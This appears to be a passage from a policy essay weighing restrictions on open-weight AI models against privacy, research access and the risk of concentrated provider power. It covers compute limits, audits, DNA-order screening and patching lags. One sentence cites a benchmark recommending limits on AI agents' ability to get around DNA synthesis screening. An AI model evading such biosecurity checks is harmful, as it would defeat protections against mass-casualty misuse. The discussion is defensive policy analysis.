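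The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade controls on chips. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. But public tools are usually hosted, so those employees were still visible to a provider. Gomes also mentions the growth of Ollama and similar programs, but this happened while open weights were freely available, so restrictions can't have caused it. Displacement is plausible, particularly for determined criminals, but nobody has measured how much of it a restriction on weights would cause.

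Gomes's alternative also works much better for large clusters than for home computers. Generating a million tokens with a model that uses 30 billion weights per token takes about 6 × 10^16 calculations. A graphics card running a video game at 50 trillion calculations a second does that many in 20 minutes. A limit low enough to stop someone from using a local chatbot all day would therefore also stop them from playing games, unless the chip could distinguish the two, which would require it to inspect what its owner does. Gomes acknowledges that civil liberties and older hardware are unsolved problems.

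### Users, organisations and targets

Fraud, hacking and making images of child abuse are crimes wherever the model runs. Police can seize a computer, and the files on it may show what its owner did with a model. Civil liability gives businesses another reason to be careful. Gomes notes that under the EU's revised product liability rules, a company that deploys a modified model can be liable for defects. But these rules do little about people who misuse a model for non-commercial reasons. Both criminal and civil law depend on finding the person responsible.

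Audits could cover a large part of private use. Organisations' servers probably generate several times as many tokens as personal computers, and banks and hospitals already answer to regulators who can demand records. An auditor could ask which models an organisation runs, who may use them and how long it keeps the logs. This would take staff time and expose confidential prompts to the auditors. It would also find little of the worst misuse, because few criminals run models on the servers of regulated organisations.

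Many harmful plans need something that a model can't provide. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon might have to order synthetic DNA, and the company that makes it can screen the order without knowing whether AI was involved. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on laboratory tasks relevant to biosecurity, recommends strengthening this kind of screening and limiting models' ability to get around it. Such checks apply to users of closed, open and stolen models alike, but only if the companies that don't yet screen orders start doing so.

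Open-weight models lag closed ones by about half a year, and cybersecurity defenders can use that time. If the testers who have GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions include the people who maintain important software, those maintainers can look for flaws in it before attackers have a similar open-weight model, which no provider can switch off.

Finding flaws is easier than getting the fixes installed. Suppose defenders have five months left after writing a fix, and a fifth of the remaining vulnerable systems install it each month. About a third will still be vulnerable when the open-weight model arrives. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw, as GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks showed. The lag is therefore most useful for software that updates itself within days. A hospital scanner or factory controller updated once a year may need other protection, such as a separate network.

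### The case for leaving private use alone

Monitoring what people run on their own computers would mostly mean monitoring innocent people. Suppose 8 million people run a local model, one in 10,000 of them is planning serious harm, and a monitoring system classifies 99% of each group correctly. It would correctly flag 792 people and wrongly flag about 80,000. The innocent majority would include therapists, lawyers and journalists who chose a local model because they have to keep other people's secrets.

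The privacy argument is strongest for people who control their own machines. Kakkad and colleagues point out that administrators of a shared local server can still read what users send.

Researchers also need weights. They can see a model's answers through an API, but with the weights they can study how it produces them, repeat an experiment years later and test safeguards without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues take the dangers of open weights seriously, but they credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. The experiments on tampering also require full access to the weights.

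Users can suddenly lose access to a hosted model, whereas downloaded weights keep working whatever a company or government decides. On 12 June 2026, concerns about cyber risk led the Commerce Department to impose a ban on Claude Fable 5 that also cut off Mythos 5. The department later reversed the ban. A business that had built its work around Fable 5 had no say in either decision. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which argues that fear of open models is helping China, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2 released its weights on 13 June, and its founder took advantage of the timing.

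Restrictions would also benefit the companies that are already strongest. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones in the US and leave leadership in open models to other countries, and that open systems aren't inherently less secure. Outside the richest countries, there are even fewer options. Gomes cites a 2024 count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips needed for AI. For many of the others, a downloaded model may be the only one that a foreign company can't withdraw.

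The most serious objection to oversight through providers is that it relies on concentrated power. If a few companies ran every capable model, they could read the questions of hundreds of millions of people and decide which ones to allow. A government that wanted to censor or spy on its citizens would need only those companies' cooperation. The concentration that makes this oversight effective against criminals would also make it dangerous if misused.

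Even US export officials once judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights without a licence "currently outweigh" the risks, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong post also called *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The post adds that US courts have treated computer code as protected speech, which could make a ban on publishing weights hard to defend.

### How supporters of restrictions reply

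Most people who want limits on the weights of the strongest models propose to control their publication, not to search private computers. Controlling publication involves a small number of developers and no surveillance of users. Models that people already have would keep working, so a therapist who needs help with notes could use one of those or a newer model that had passed its tests.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, an online essay about proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that nearly all of his defences assume bad actors don't have the model's weights, and so don't carry over to open models. The objection holds for account bans and monitoring, but not for defences in general, since DNA screening and software repairs work against any attacker.

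*ABC-Bench* supports leaving the most dangerous abilities out of widely available models while giving accredited researchers access to them. That would preserve some research, but if the developer decides who is accredited, it can turn away its critics. The proposal is much more convincing when an independent body controls access.

The best reply is that a developer can never take back a dangerous model once it is published, while a government that holds back a harmless one can allow its release three months later. But delay has drawbacks too, and temporary restrictions often become permanent. This difference justifies delaying a model that testers have good reason to think could help cause mass deaths, but it is a poor reason to delay every model that might write a better scam email, since people can already download many that do.

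None of these replies deals with developers in other countries. If the US restricted only American weights, people could still download Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, and the restriction would mainly hurt American developers of open models. MacCarthy wants the US safety review to cover open weights. Companies and the people defending software could at least learn from such a review what a Chinese model can do. Stopping the model's release would take China's agreement, or a decision by its developer to keep the weights private.
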